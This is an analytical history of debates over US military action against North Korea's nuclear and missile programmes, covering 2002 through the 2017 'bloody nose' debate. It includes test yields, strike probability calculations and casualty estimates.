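On 14 November 2002 the United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments, which the Agreed Framework had set at 500,000 tonnes a year. A week later North Korea declared that the agreement had collapsed, and on 12 December it announced that it would restart its reactor. Between 21 and 24 December its technicians removed or disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras at the reactor, the cooling pond, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant. The inspectors had to leave by the end of the month.

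On 10 January 2003 North Korea became the first state to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It called the withdrawal "automatic and immediate" because it had already served 89 of the required 90 days' notice in 1993. It also said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons and wanted the reactor for electricity.

Pollack suspects that North Korea had planned these steps carefully and that their speed surprised Washington. He blames both governments, North Korea for secretly skirting its obligations and the United States for going to Pyongyang with an ultimatum and no plan for replacing the freeze if it ended.

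### Where the fuel rods went

At the end of 2002, the about 8,000 fuel rods that operators had unloaded in 1994 were still under water beside the reactor. North Korean and American workers had sealed them in 400 steel canisters. In January 2003, Ashton Carter and Perry warned in *The Crisis Last Time*, in The New York Times, that North Korea could separate the plutonium within weeks, after which it "could be moved anywhere".

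On 31 January 2003, *Satellites Said to See Activity at North Korean Nuclear Site* (Sanger and Schmitt, 2003) reported that American satellites had seen trucks pulling up to the storage building throughout January. The images did not show what the trucks were carrying. Analysts thought workers were taking the fuel rods either into hiding or to the reprocessing plant, and one official said the North Koreans had made no real effort to conceal the activity.

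Four days later, Ashton Carter told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that North Korea was trucking the rods somewhere they could not be inspected or "entombed by an airstrike". He was relying on news reports. That September, he wrote only that the North "may have been able to" do this, in *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* in Harvard Magazine.

He was probably wrong about the destination. In January 2004 North Korea invited a private American delegation to Yongbyon that included Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium specialist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, Hecker (2004) told the same Senate committee that thin ice covered the storage pool, many canisters stood open and others were missing. When he worried about the ones that were still closed, his hosts let him pick one at random and opened it under water, and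 it was empty.

The staff told Hecker that the trucks had gone only to the reprocessing plant, also at Yongbyon, and that the plant had run from mid-January to the end of June 2003. They gave its capacity as 375 kg of uranium a day. At that rate, 50 tonnes of fuel would take about 133 days, which fits within those five and a half months. They then brought out a box with two glass jars, one of which, they said, held 200 grams of plutonium metal. Hecker held that jar in a gloved hand. It was heavy for its size and slightly warm in an unheated building, and a radiation counter responded to the box. He thought this was consistent with plutonium, but he could not prove that the metal was plutonium or that it had come from these rods.

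Few people believed North Korea when it claimed in April 2003 that it had finished reprocessing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Evidence from outside the country was patchy. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to contain, and the United States was thought to have detectors for it in South Korea and at sea (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). South Korea saw smoke over the complex in late April but would not conclude that reprocessing had begun, according to *Gov't Confirms Smoke at NK Nuclear Plant* (2003). In July, VOA relayed a newspaper report that American sensors had found krypton-85 and that it seemed to come from somewhere other than Yongbyon, perhaps a second plant inside a mountain. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Reportedly Operating Secret Nuclear Facility* (2003) described the evidence for this as inconclusive.

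If Hecker's hosts told him the truth, the rods had gone from one known building to another, and an air strike could still have reached the plutonium for some time after the trucks appeared. Until the operators dissolved the rods, the plutonium remained inside intensely radioactive fuel. Pentagon officials told Sanger and Schmitt that a precision strike on the reprocessing plant, which was above ground and away from towns, could still set the programme back by years. The chance to destroy the plutonium shrank over the following months as plutonium metal came out of the plant.

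After that, the 1994 plan to entomb the plutonium would no longer have worked. Hecker cited an estimate that the rods had contained 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, and North Korea could now divide the metal among a dozen hiding places. American aircraft could still have destroyed every building at Yongbyon, but North Korea would have kept enough plutonium for five or six bombs, plus whatever it had made before 1992.

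### Why the Bush administration did not strike

South Korean and American officials had hinted that reprocessing was the line North Korea must not cross, according to the Arms Control Association's *Steering Between Red Lines*. North Korea seems to have taken this seriously, as Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker in 2004 that he worried Washington would use the delegation's findings as a pretext to attack. By its own account, North Korea had finished reprocessing six months earlier, and the United States had not used force.

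Iraq is the usual explanation for why the United States did not bomb the reprocessing plant. Bush signed the congressional resolution on Iraq hours before his officials disclosed what Kelly had heard in Pyongyang, and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, in the middle of the period when the plant was supposedly running. Pollack, writing that month, judged that the United States had neither the wish nor the means to open a second front and was putting off decisions about Korea. Sanger and Schmitt reported that some officials thought Bush did not want to distract other governments from Iraq. Neither source had access to the internal deliberations, but the timing fits. Bombing one building would not have taken many aircraft, but the United States would have needed the forces it had in the Gulf if North Korea had retaliated.

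South Korea opposed an attack even more plainly than in 1994. Roh Moo-hyun, who won the presidency in December 2002, said at New Year that American policy towards the North was a matter of life and death for South Koreans but not for Americans (Sigal, *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003*). In February he said that he was "against even consideration" of an attack and was willing to differ with the United States if that helped to prevent a war (Fox News, *South Korean President-Elect Opposes Attack on North Korea*). In May, shortly before meeting Bush, he told The Washington Times (2003) that the mere thought of a military conflict was "a calamity for us". He wanted Bush to exempt North Korea from the American doctrine of attacking hostile states before they could use weapons of mass destruction.

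There is less evidence that Roh changed anyone's mind in Washington. Bush kept saying that all options were on the table. In January Roh seemed to reveal that senior American officials had discussed an attack the month before, but Washington denied knowing of any such talks (CBS News' *South Korea*). Roh's office then said he had been referring to press reports (Fox News' *S. Korea Says President-Elect Didn't Mean to Suggest U.S. Planned Attack*). Pollack does list a "profound crisis" in the alliance among the likely results of a strike, along with a major North Korean attack on the South. Pollack also says that American planners knew they had no realistic way to eliminate the North's nuclear potential.

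The six-party talks between the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began in August 2003. By then North Korea claimed to have finished reprocessing, so the talks cannot explain why the United States left the plant alone that spring. They did reflect the administration's existing view that China and the other neighbours had more influence over North Korea than Washington did. The talks better explain the later restraint, because a strike would have wrecked them. In September 2005 the United States declared in a joint statement that it had "no intention to attack or invade" the North (Sigal (2007)).

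Officials also told Sanger and Schmitt that they did not know where the enrichment programme was. One predicted that if the United States bombed the plutonium plant, the North Koreans would simply "speed up on the uranium program". Washington's suspicions about enrichment had led it to abandon the freeze that kept the plutonium plant shut, and they were now also a reason not to bomb it. Pollack adds that the administration did not think a few more North Korean weapons would change very much. That may be the most important of these explanations, because a government that expects little harm from a programme will not risk a war to stop it.

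### The proposal to destroy a missile on its launch pad

In June 2006 North Korea was preparing its first long-range missile test since 1998, of a Taepodong-2 with an estimated range of up to 6,700 km. Ashton Carter and Perry (2006), in *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, proposed that the United States tell North Korea to drain the fuel and put the missile away, and destroy it on the pad if the North refused. They called this preemption, but it would have been a preventive strike, because nobody thought North Korea was about to attack.

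They recommended a single cruise missile with an ordinary explosive warhead, fired from a submarine. The Taepodong was several storeys tall, thin-skinned and full of fuel, so a hit would probably make it explode. Its crew could do nothing to protect it, even with warning. They thought waiting to shoot it down in flight was worse, because American missile defences were unreliable and North Korean engineers would by then have most of the test data. North Korea could use the data to build more missiles and hide them in tunnels.

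Carter and Perry accepted that South Korea would "vigorously oppose" the strike and thought its opposition would help to protect it. The attack would not use South Korean territory or forces, and the North would have little reason to shell a neighbour that had publicly objected and was trying to improve relations. They also argued that Kim Jong Il knew invading the South would end his regime within weeks. Under their plan, the United States would warn him beforehand that the only target was one missile, and would send more air and naval forces to the region in case he retaliated anyway.

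This was a striking change for Perry, who had rejected the 1994 plan because he expected the North to retaliate. A single missile is a much smaller target than a nuclear complex, and relations between the two Koreas had improved since 1994. But the proposal relied on North Korean officers recognising that the strike was limited while American reinforcements were arriving. In 1994 the same combination had been one of the most likely ways for a war to start by mistake.

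Vice President Dick Cheney rejected the idea of a pre-emptive strike the day it appeared. If you are going to attack another country, he said, "you'd better be prepared to not just fire one shot". He meant that even if one missile was enough to hit the target, the United States would have to be ready for retaliation and whatever followed. The national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, said the solution was for North Korea to keep to its moratorium on missile tests and return to the talks. Mannion (2006) reports both replies in *Cheney Rebuffs Call For Pre-Emptive Strike On North Korean Missile Site*.

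Opinion outside the government was divided. A columnist in The Washington Times (2006) doubted Perry's assumption that North Korea would not fire the 11,000 guns aimed at Seoul. Brookings' *Preemption and North Korea* called the proposal "provocative and serious" and gave several reasons why a strike could make sense. The Council for a Livable World's *U.S. Should Destroy N. Korean Missile — With Diplomacy* (2006) criticised the proposal and praised Republican senators who wanted direct talks.

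North Korea launched the missile on 4 July, American time, and it failed less than a minute into its flight. Carter and Perry still defended their proposal to strike it in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*. They argued that even a failed test yields data, that a strike had been the least provocative way to enforce a limit, and that "next time it will only be riskier". Their critics could answer that the United States would have risked a war to destroy a missile that broke up by itself.

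In 1994 the same two men had planned to destroy the North's means of making plutonium. By 2006 they estimated that the North had obtained enough plutonium for six to eight bombs since 2003, but they did not suggest attacking any of it. Their target was the missile, which was in the open at a location they knew exactly.

### The tests of 2006 and 2009

On 9 October 2006 North Korea exploded a nuclear device in a tunnel at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. Seismic stations around the world detected it within minutes. Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outwards on the rock in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, and the two produce different mixtures of waves.

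The seismic waves alone could not show that the explosion was nuclear, because it was small enough that North Korea could, with some effort, have faked it with several hundred tonnes of ordinary explosive. Radioactive material in the air proved that it was nuclear. American aircraft collected radioactive debris two days after the test. Fission also produces radioactive isotopes of xenon, a largely unreactive gas that can seep out through cracks in rock, and a monitoring station in northern Canada later detected xenon that matched a release from Korea.

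The second test, on 25 May 2009, was larger.

| | October 2006 | May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude (test-ban monitoring network) | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Estimated yield | Under 1 kiloton | A few kilotons |
| Radioactive traces | Yes | None reported |
| Security Council response | Resolution 1718 | Resolution 1874 |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 released about 21. Estimates of the 2009 yield mostly run from two to seven kilotons. The range is wide because the same explosion produces a weaker signal if it is deeper or in softer rock, and outsiders did not know the depth or the type of rock precisely. They can compare the two tests with more confidence, since both took place under the same mountains. On the usual formula, a tenfold increase in yield raises the magnitude by about three quarters of a unit, so the difference in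 magnitude between the tests implies that the second explosion was roughly four times as powerful as the first. The lack of xenon in 2009 probably means that the tunnel was well sealed. Few people doubted that the test was nuclear, because faking it would have required thousands of tonnes of conventional explosive.

Most specialists judged the 2006 test a partial failure. North Korea had told China just beforehand to expect about four kilotons, but the test produced less than one. Other countries' first tests had generally produced ten or more. In a plutonium bomb, conventional explosives squeeze a core from all sides within microseconds. If the squeeze is uneven, or a stray neutron sets off the chain reaction too early, the core blows itself apart before much of it has reacted. The engineers may also have been trying for a small device that would fit on a missile, which is harder to get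 right than a large one. Even so, the figure given to China suggests the result disappointed them.

Two days after the first test, a reporter asked Bush why he was warning North Korea again when earlier warnings had achieved so little. Bush raised the question of military action himself, according to the transcript in PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Rules Out Military Attack on North Korea*. He said that a president "must try all diplomatic measures before we commit our military", and that diplomacy had already run its course in Iraq but not in Korea. He did not say that North Korea's bomb had made an attack too dangerous, although a president would have good reason not to say so in public.

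The Security Council passed Resolution 1718 unanimously within a week. The resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, goods useful for its nuclear and missile programmes, and luxuries. Resolution 1874, in June 2009, extended the ban to almost all North Korean arms exports and called on states to inspect suspicious cargo. The Council adopted both under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers only measures short of force, so neither resolution authorised an attack.

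Between the two tests, diplomacy briefly restored the freeze. North Korea shut down the reactor in 2007 in return for fuel oil and blew up its cooling tower in 2008, but the talks then stalled over how to verify what it had declared. In April 2009 it launched a long-range rocket. When the UN Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors again, having given up none of its separated plutonium.

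### What a test proves

In 2004, Hecker's North Korean hosts asked him whether he now believed in their "deterrent". He replied that a deterrent requires at least the ability to make plutonium metal, to design and build a device that explodes, and to fit that device into a delivery system. At Yongbyon he had seen good evidence of the first ability but none of the other two.

The 2006 test showed that North Korean engineers could produce a nuclear explosion, though a poor one, and by 2009 they could produce a better one. A test in a tunnel reveals very little about whether a state can deliver a bomb by missile. The test device can be large and fragile, and it sits still at a steady temperature while technicians check the wiring. A warhead has to be light enough for the missile and survive the vibration of launch and, on a long-range missile, the heat and sudden slowing of re-entry. A test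 also doesn't show how many more bombs a state has. Each test used up several kilograms of North Korea's plutonium.

However, a crude bomb could in principle be delivered by ship or aircraft instead of by missile, or exploded in a tunnel under an invading army. North Korea also had perhaps 30 Nodong missiles by 2003, according to Pollack, with a range of up to 1,300 km, enough to reach targets throughout Japan. In 2009, nobody outside the country could say whether it had a warhead that would fit one.

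### Which event closed the military option?

The evidence favours dating the end of the military option to the first half of 2003, at least for a strike meant to keep North Korea from having an arsenal. People often date it to the first nuclear test, in October 2006, on the grounds that nobody attacks a country that has the bomb, but by then the material for an arsenal had been out of reach for three years.

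For a rough calculation, suppose a strike would have stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for five years. The reactor made about 6 kg a year, so the strike would have prevented about 30 kg of new plutonium. In early January 2003 it could also have buried the 25 to 30 kg in the rods. By July it could no longer do so, and the amount of plutonium a strike could deny North Korea had fallen by nearly half. The harm a strike could prevent probably fell by more, because a state's first few bombs do the most to deter an attack.

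Under the decision rule set out earlier, q × H > r × W, a strike that removes less of the harm is worthwhile only at a lower risk of war. The earlier example put the harm from the programme, H, at 100,000 expected deaths and the harm from a war, W, at 500,000. If a strike removes 80% of the programme's harm (q), it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it starts a war (r) is below 16%. If the loss of the fuel reduces q to 30%, that chance has to be below 6%, and few people who knew Korea would have assured a president that it was that low.

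Suppose the test then leads planners to believe that, in a war, there is a one-in-ten chance of a bomb reaching a city and killing 300,000 people. This adds 30,000 expected deaths to the war's toll, and the limit falls only slightly, from 6% to 5.7%. The bomb makes more difference to planners who expect fewer deaths from the artillery. For a planner who expected a conventional war to kill only 50,000 people, the limit would fall from 60% to under 40%.

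There are two objections to putting the date in 2003. First, a strike after the fuel had gone could still have limited the North to the plutonium it already had. Hecker thought it could not produce much more than 6 kg a year without major construction that would be hard to hide, so Yongbyon remained a worthwhile target for anyone content to limit the arsenal. Second, the military option may have closed before 2003. In 1994, when all the fuel was in one pond and the North had at most two bombs, Perry judged that the retaliation would be unacceptable. If he was right, the option was already closed when the fuel was removed, but the removal meant that better defences for Seoul would no longer be enough to reopen it.

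The tests still changed the calculation in ways that averages like the ones above understate. Before October 2006 an American planner could argue that North Korea's bombs might not exist or might not work. The CIA itself had said for most of the 1990s that the North had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, then in late 2001 and 2002 that the weapons existed, before returning to the older wording in January 2003. After the test, anyone recommending an attack had to assume that the North had a few usable bombs, and could not say where they were. The worst case was no longer only the shelling of Seoul. It might now be a nuclear explosion there or in Tokyo, so Japan also had a reason to want a say in the decision.

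The bomb also weakened the threat that was supposed to deter retaliation. In 1994 Ashton Carter wanted to warn North Korea's leaders that retaliating would end their regime, and he and Perry relied on the same warning in 2006. Leaders who have nuclear weapons and believe their regime is about to fall anyway have much less reason to hold back. No public record shows an American official rejecting a strike between 2006 and 2009 for this reason, and the Bush administration had shown little interest in one even before the test. But while Yongbyon was North Korea's only source of fissile material, bombing it could at least have kept the arsenal from growing.

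## 2010 to 2017: hidden enrichment, long-range missiles and the last serious strike debate

In November 2010 North Korea gave outsiders good reason to doubt that Yongbyon was its only source of fissile material. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes how his hosts took him to an observation deck overlooking more than a thousand centrifuges.

### The centrifuge hall and the search for others

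Hecker had expected a few small cascades. His guides told him the plant had 2,000 centrifuges and was making low-enriched fuel for a small light-water reactor under construction nearby. He could not confirm that the machines were running, but he thought the engineers had either done what they claimed or soon would. If they rearranged the cascades, the plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When Hecker said foreigners would worry about this, an official replied that they could think what they wanted.

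The building was as worrying as the centrifuges in it, because outsiders had not noticed its conversion even though satellites photographed Yongbyon constantly. It was the old fuel-rod workshop, which Hecker had walked through in February 2008. The North Koreans said they had begun converting it in April 2009, the month they expelled the inspectors. Hecker's greatest concern was that a second plant, at least as large and set up to make bomb material, existed somewhere else. The North Koreans had installed 2,000 centrifuges in 19 months, whereas Iran had needed about 20 years to get cascades of this size working, so they had probably practised elsewhere first.

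One possible enrichment site was a walled compound at Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang. According to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018), a satellite photographed its main hall under construction in April 2002. An American intelligence source told the magazine that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear purpose until 2010. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, found the site in 2018 by ruling out other large buildings in the area. In eight winter images, snow covered the neighbouring roofs but never the roof of the main hall, so something inside was producing heat. Lewis said his team still could not tell whether the building was an enrichment plant.

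Specialists continued to disagree about Kangson. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) rejected the identification, but reasoned that North Korea ought to have at least three enrichment facilities, including one for research. In September 2024 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un, who had succeeded his father in 2011, inspecting centrifuges. Analysts matched the photographs to Kangson, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). The building was by then about twenty years old. Other possible enrichment sites include an aircraft factory at Kusong that may once have held up to 300 centrifuges, according to The Korea Times (2026).

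Enrichment also made it harder to estimate how many bombs North Korea had. Outsiders could estimate the most plutonium it could have produced, because they knew the reactor's power and could see when it was running. They could not do the same for uranium without knowing how many centrifuges there were. In 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had enough fissile material for at least 60 weapons and was adding enough for 12 more each year. The Diplomat's source said that this estimate assumed production at Kangson as well as Yongbyon. American intelligence put Kangson's output at twice Yongbyon's, while Lewis's measurements of the floor implied only about 20% more. An attacker would therefore have had no way of knowing whether a strike had destroyed all the bombs.

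Hecker did not think the hall had fundamentally changed the security of the United States or its allies, because North Korea already had enough plutonium for four to eight simple bombs. He also wrote that a military attack was "out of the question".

### The nuclear tests of 2013 to 2017

Under Kim Jong Un, North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests, all at Punggye-ri.

| Date | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) | What North Korea said it had tested |
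|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | About 6–15 | A smaller, lighter bomb |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | About 6–15 | A hydrogen bomb |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | About 10–25 | A standardised missile warhead |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | About 110–330 | A hydrogen bomb for an ICBM |

Few specialists believed the first hydrogen-bomb claim, because the explosion was no larger than the one in 2013. The second claim, in 2017, was much more plausible. American intelligence put the yield at 140 kilotons. Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019), in *Yield Estimates for the Six North Korean Nuclear Tests*, later modelled the seismic waves from all six explosions and put the last at 148 to 328 kilotons, most likely about 250, according to Defense One's *North Korea’s Nuclear Bomb Is Much Bigger than Previously Thought* (2019). The Norwegian seismic institute NORSAR also estimated 250 kilotons, in *Summing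 up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*. An explosion of this size was likely a hydrogen bomb, but this isn't proven because seismic waves cannot reveal a bomb's design.

The higher yield partly made up for inaccurate missiles. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 250-kiloton bomb destroys about five times the area of a 20-kiloton one. A warhead that missed the centre of a city by a few kilometres would still destroy much of the city.

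### The ICBM flights of 2017

North Korea flew its first ICBM on 4 July 2017, a second on 28 July and a larger model on 29 November. It fired all three almost straight up, so that they fell into the sea west of Japan instead of flying over it. Analysts can use the height of such a flight to work out how far the missile would have gone on a flatter path.

The first missile rose to about 2,800 km, which implied a range of at least 6,700 km, enough to reach Alaska. The second rose to about 3,700 km, which implied a range of around 10,000 km, enough to reach the American west coast and perhaps Chicago. The November missile rose to almost 4,500 km. On a normal path it could have flown about 13,000 km and reached anywhere in the United States. These ranges depend on the weight of the payload, which outsiders did not know. If the missiles carried light dummies, their range with a real warhead would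 be shorter.

The flights also left re-entry unproven. A warhead on a steep path passes through the thick lower atmosphere quickly, while one on a normal path heats up for longer, so surviving a steep descent does not guarantee surviving a normal one. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that North Korea had not yet demonstrated a re-entry vehicle that could survive. *North Korea unveils new facility to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that some experts still had the same doubt in June 2026.

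The launches showed how much had changed since 2006, when Ashton Carter and Perry proposed destroying a missile that was being fuelled on a known launch pad. In 2017 the crews drove their missiles to three different places and launched two of them at night.

### The case for using force

On 8 August 2017 President Donald Trump warned that if North Korea made more threats, "they will be met with fire and fury like the world has never seen". North Korea answered that it was considering firing missiles into the sea near Guam, an American territory with a large air base. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" the country.

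His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, a serving general, made the more careful case. Pak, Terry and Klingner report in *Ex-CIA analysts explain why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire* that he and other officials had been speaking of "preventive war" and saying that America was "running out of time". McMaster doubted that deterrence, which had worked against the Soviet Union, would work against a government as brutal as Kim's. He also worried that Kim, once he had a working ICBM, might sell nuclear weapons or use them to blackmail the United States into leaving South Korea. The threat of force was also useful in diplomacy, because it gave North Korea and China a reason to take sanctions seriously.

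John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations who was then outside the government, wanted to go further. In The Wall Street Journal in February 2018, he argued that the United States could lawfully strike first. American intelligence about North Korea was so poor, he wrote, that waiting until the last minute would risk striking only after the North could deliver a nuclear weapon. Bolton called this self-defence against an imminent threat, but he was arguing for a preventive strike, since the North had not finished building the capability he wanted to stop. Two months earlier the defence secretary, James Mattis, had said the North's ICBM was not an imminent threat.

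The urgency came from North Korea's work on an ICBM that could reach the United States. North Korea could probably already hit South Korea and Japan with nuclear weapons, so a strike was no longer safe for them, though it still was for Americans at home. Senator Lindsey Graham drew this distinction bluntly in August 2017, when he said Trump had told him that if thousands had to die in a war to stop Kim, they would die "over there". Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president, replied in a speech that month that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent.

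The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge*, updated that November, set out seven military options, ranging from withdrawing American troops to overthrowing the regime. Two involved air strikes, one on ICBM sites and the other on nuclear facilities more widely. The report recommended none of the options. It said supporters of striking the nuclear facilities might argue that this would eliminate more of the programme than any option short of changing the regime, but it also cited experts who expected such strikes to set the programme back by several years "at best".

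### What it would take to find and destroy every weapon

In September 2017 Ted Lieu and Ruben Gallego, two Democratic congressmen, asked the Pentagon what a war with North Korea would involve. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff replied on 27 October that a ground invasion was the only way to "locate and destroy – with complete certainty" every part of the nuclear programme. He added that even the roughest casualty figures would be very hard to calculate (The New Daily, *North Korea*, 2017). He also offered a classified briefing on weapons in deep underground sites, VOA reported. Sixteen members of Congress, all military veterans and all but one Democrats, issued a joint statement on the letter (Talmazan, *Pentagon says ground troops would be needed to destroy weapons stockpiles*, 2017).

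"Complete certainty" is a demanding standard, and Dumont seems to have been quoting the congressmen's wording. He did not write that air strikes would achieve little. But an invasion would be a poor way to disarm a state that already had nuclear weapons. According to South Korean official sources cited by the Congressional Research Service, the United States could send up to 690,000 troops and 160 ships as reinforcements in a war. North Korea would see them coming, and its leaders could use their nuclear weapons at any point before soldiers reached the tunnels.

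The alternative was a counterforce strike, a sudden attack from the air on the nuclear weapons themselves. Even with very good weapons, the attacker would probably have missed at least one target. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each nuclear weapon, independent of the others. The chance of destroying all *n* weapons is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 weapons and 5% for 60. On average, one weapon out of 20 survives, or three out of 60. To have a 90% chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a success rate per weapon of about 99.5% against 20 and 99.8% against 60.

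These figures assume that the attacker knows where every weapon is. If each weapon has a one-in-five chance of being somewhere the attacker has not found, the probability of destroying it falls from 0.95 to 0.76 (0.8 × 0.95), and the chance of destroying them all falls almost to zero.

Independence is also unrealistic, because one mistake can spoil many attacks at once. A leak might give North Korea an hour's warning, and its crews would then move many launchers. Suppose there is a 90% chance that surprise holds, and the attacker destroys each weapon with probability 0.99 if it holds and 0.59 if it fails. The average probability is still 0.95.

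| Assumption | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average survivors of 20 | Chance of destroying all 60 | Average survivors of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known locations, independent attacks | 36% | 1 | 5% | 3 |
| One weapon in five unlocated | 0.4% | 4.8 | Almost zero | 14.4 |
| Known locations, linked failures | 74% | 1 | 49% | 3 |

Linked failures make complete success more likely, which might appeal to someone willing to take the risk. But they also make the bad outcome much worse, because about 8 of 20 weapons, or 25 of 60, survive if surprise fails. A president would also have no good way to check beforehand whether the chance of keeping the secret was 90% or 60%.

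The probabilities in these examples are invented, and some planners may have had reason to hope for better odds. North Korea also might not have been able to use a surviving bomb, since it may have had fewer working missiles than warheads, and an attack might have cut its leaders off from the missile crews. Still, it is hard to find plausible figures for 2017 that would have let an adviser promise that no bomb would survive, particularly when nobody knew how many there were.

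### The "bloody nose" and how Kim might read it

A limited strike might frighten North Korea even if the United States could not be confident of disarming it. Under the idea that reporters called a "bloody nose", the United States would answer a missile test or other provocation with a carefully targeted attack on one military site, such as a launch site, according to Axios' *Why a "bloody nose" strike on North Korea is a terrible idea* (2018). *The Myth of the Limited Strike on North Korea* (Denmark, 2018) reports that some Americans wanted to strike all of the North's known nuclear test and missile launch facilities if it tested a bomb in the open air over the Pacific.

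A limited strike would destroy very little, so almost all of its value would have to come from changing Kim's mind. He would stop testing because he saw that the United States was willing to attack. He would also not retaliate, because he had lost only one site and would lose his regime in a full war. For this to work, he had to believe both that the Americans would stop if he did nothing and that they would destroy him if he hit back.

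A limited strike looks much like a disarming one in the first few minutes. If Kim thought his whole arsenal was under attack, he would have a reason to use it before he lost it. The Americans could tell him the strike was limited, but a country planning a surprise disarming attack would send the same message.

Suppose Kim thinks that if he waits, he will survive a limited strike but not a disarming one, and that if he fires his nuclear weapons, he has a 10% chance of survival whatever the Americans intended. Then he should fire only if he is more than 90% sure that the attack is a disarming one, which is somewhat reassuring for supporters of a strike. But if he believes that using one or two bombs early might shock his enemies into stopping, and that this gives him a 40% chance of survival, he should fire once he is more than 60% sure.

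American precautions would have pushed Kim towards the more frightening interpretation. At least 100,000 Americans lived in South Korea, and by some estimates as many as 500,000. Flying them out before a strike would have looked like preparation for war, but leaving them there would have exposed them to North Korean retaliation. Sending reinforcements first posed the same dilemma, as it had in 1994 and in the 2006 proposal to strike a missile on its launch pad.

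Kim could also have retaliated without using nuclear weapons. Pak, Terry and Klingner, three former CIA analysts, expected him to attack a target such as an American base in South Korea to show that he would not be intimidated. The United States would then have had to respond, and a war could have grown out of steps that each side thought limited. This seems more likely than an immediate nuclear launch, and it could happen even if Kim understood that the strike was limited, since he might still decide that he could not risk looking weak. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, called the assumption that he would hold back a "sucker's bet", according to Atlantic Sentinel's *Don’t Risk War with North Korea* (2018).

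### Victor Cha's objection

The White House had chosen Victor Cha, a Korea specialist who had served under George W. Bush, as ambassador to Seoul, and the South Korean government had already approved him. In January 2018 newspapers reported that the White House had dropped him after he disagreed with National Security Council officials over a limited strike (The Korea Times, 2018). Cha published his objections to the strike at once.

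In *Giving North Korea a 'Bloody Nose' Carries a Huge Risk to Americans*, Cha (2018) accepted most of McMaster's description of the threat. He thought North Korea would sell nuclear weapons and use its missiles to blackmail the United States into abandoning its allies. But he argued that a strike would only delay the programme, because much of it was deep underground at unknown sites that bombs could not reach. He preferred military pressure short of an attack.

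His best-known argument was that the case for a strike was inconsistent. "If we believe that Kim is undeterrable without such a strike", he asked, why would a strike deter him from responding in kind? The Week's *Ambassador candidate dropped by Trump administration warns against preventive strikes* quotes the passage in full. The argument is strong against anyone who thought Kim was irrational, but weaker against someone who thought he was rational but greedy. A supporter of the strike could consistently believe that Kim might sell a bomb or bully South Korea if he expected to get away with it, but would be unwilling to start a war that would end his rule.

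But that reply undermines most of the case for urgency. If fear of losing his regime would make Kim accept an American strike on one of his bases, it would presumably also keep him from firing an ICBM at Los Angeles. The remaining dangers, blackmail and sales, would be serious, but the United States could also try to deter or intercept them. The case for a limited strike therefore depended on Kim being reckless enough to be dangerous with an ICBM and cautious enough to accept being bombed. This is possible, but nobody in the public debate offered much evidence for it.

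### What the casualty studies assumed

In August 2017 Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, told an interviewer that "there's no military solution here, they got us". He wanted somebody to show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die from conventional weapons in the first half hour. Ten million is the city's entire population, and no serious study of conventional weapons estimates a death toll close to that.

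Published estimates from this period and shortly afterwards measure quite different things. The main ones are from the Congressional Research Service, 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) and *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett, 2020), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

| Source | Attack | Estimated toll |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | First days of a war, conventional weapons only | 30,000–300,000 dead |
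| 38 North | 25 nuclear missiles fired at Seoul and Tokyo, yields of 15–25 kilotons | 400,000–2 million dead |
| 38 North | The same with hydrogen bombs, up to 250 kilotons | 1.3–3.8 million dead |
| Barnett | One hour of artillery fire on central Seoul | Up to 130,000 casualties, about 10,700 of them dead |
| Barnett | One hour of artillery fire along the whole border | About 205,000 dead and wounded |

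The Congressional Research Service passed on other people's estimates rather than modelling the war itself, and linked them to a belief that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. That rate looks much too high. Anderson and Press's *Lost Seoul?* counts only about 162 heavy guns and 162 rocket launchers that could take part. Each launcher fires at most 22 rockets in a salvo, and each gun about two shells every five minutes, so North Korea could fire at most around 3,600 rounds in the first minute, and far fewer after that while the crews reloaded. Reaching 10,000 would take nearly every long-range gun and launcher it owns, including those near the Chinese border.

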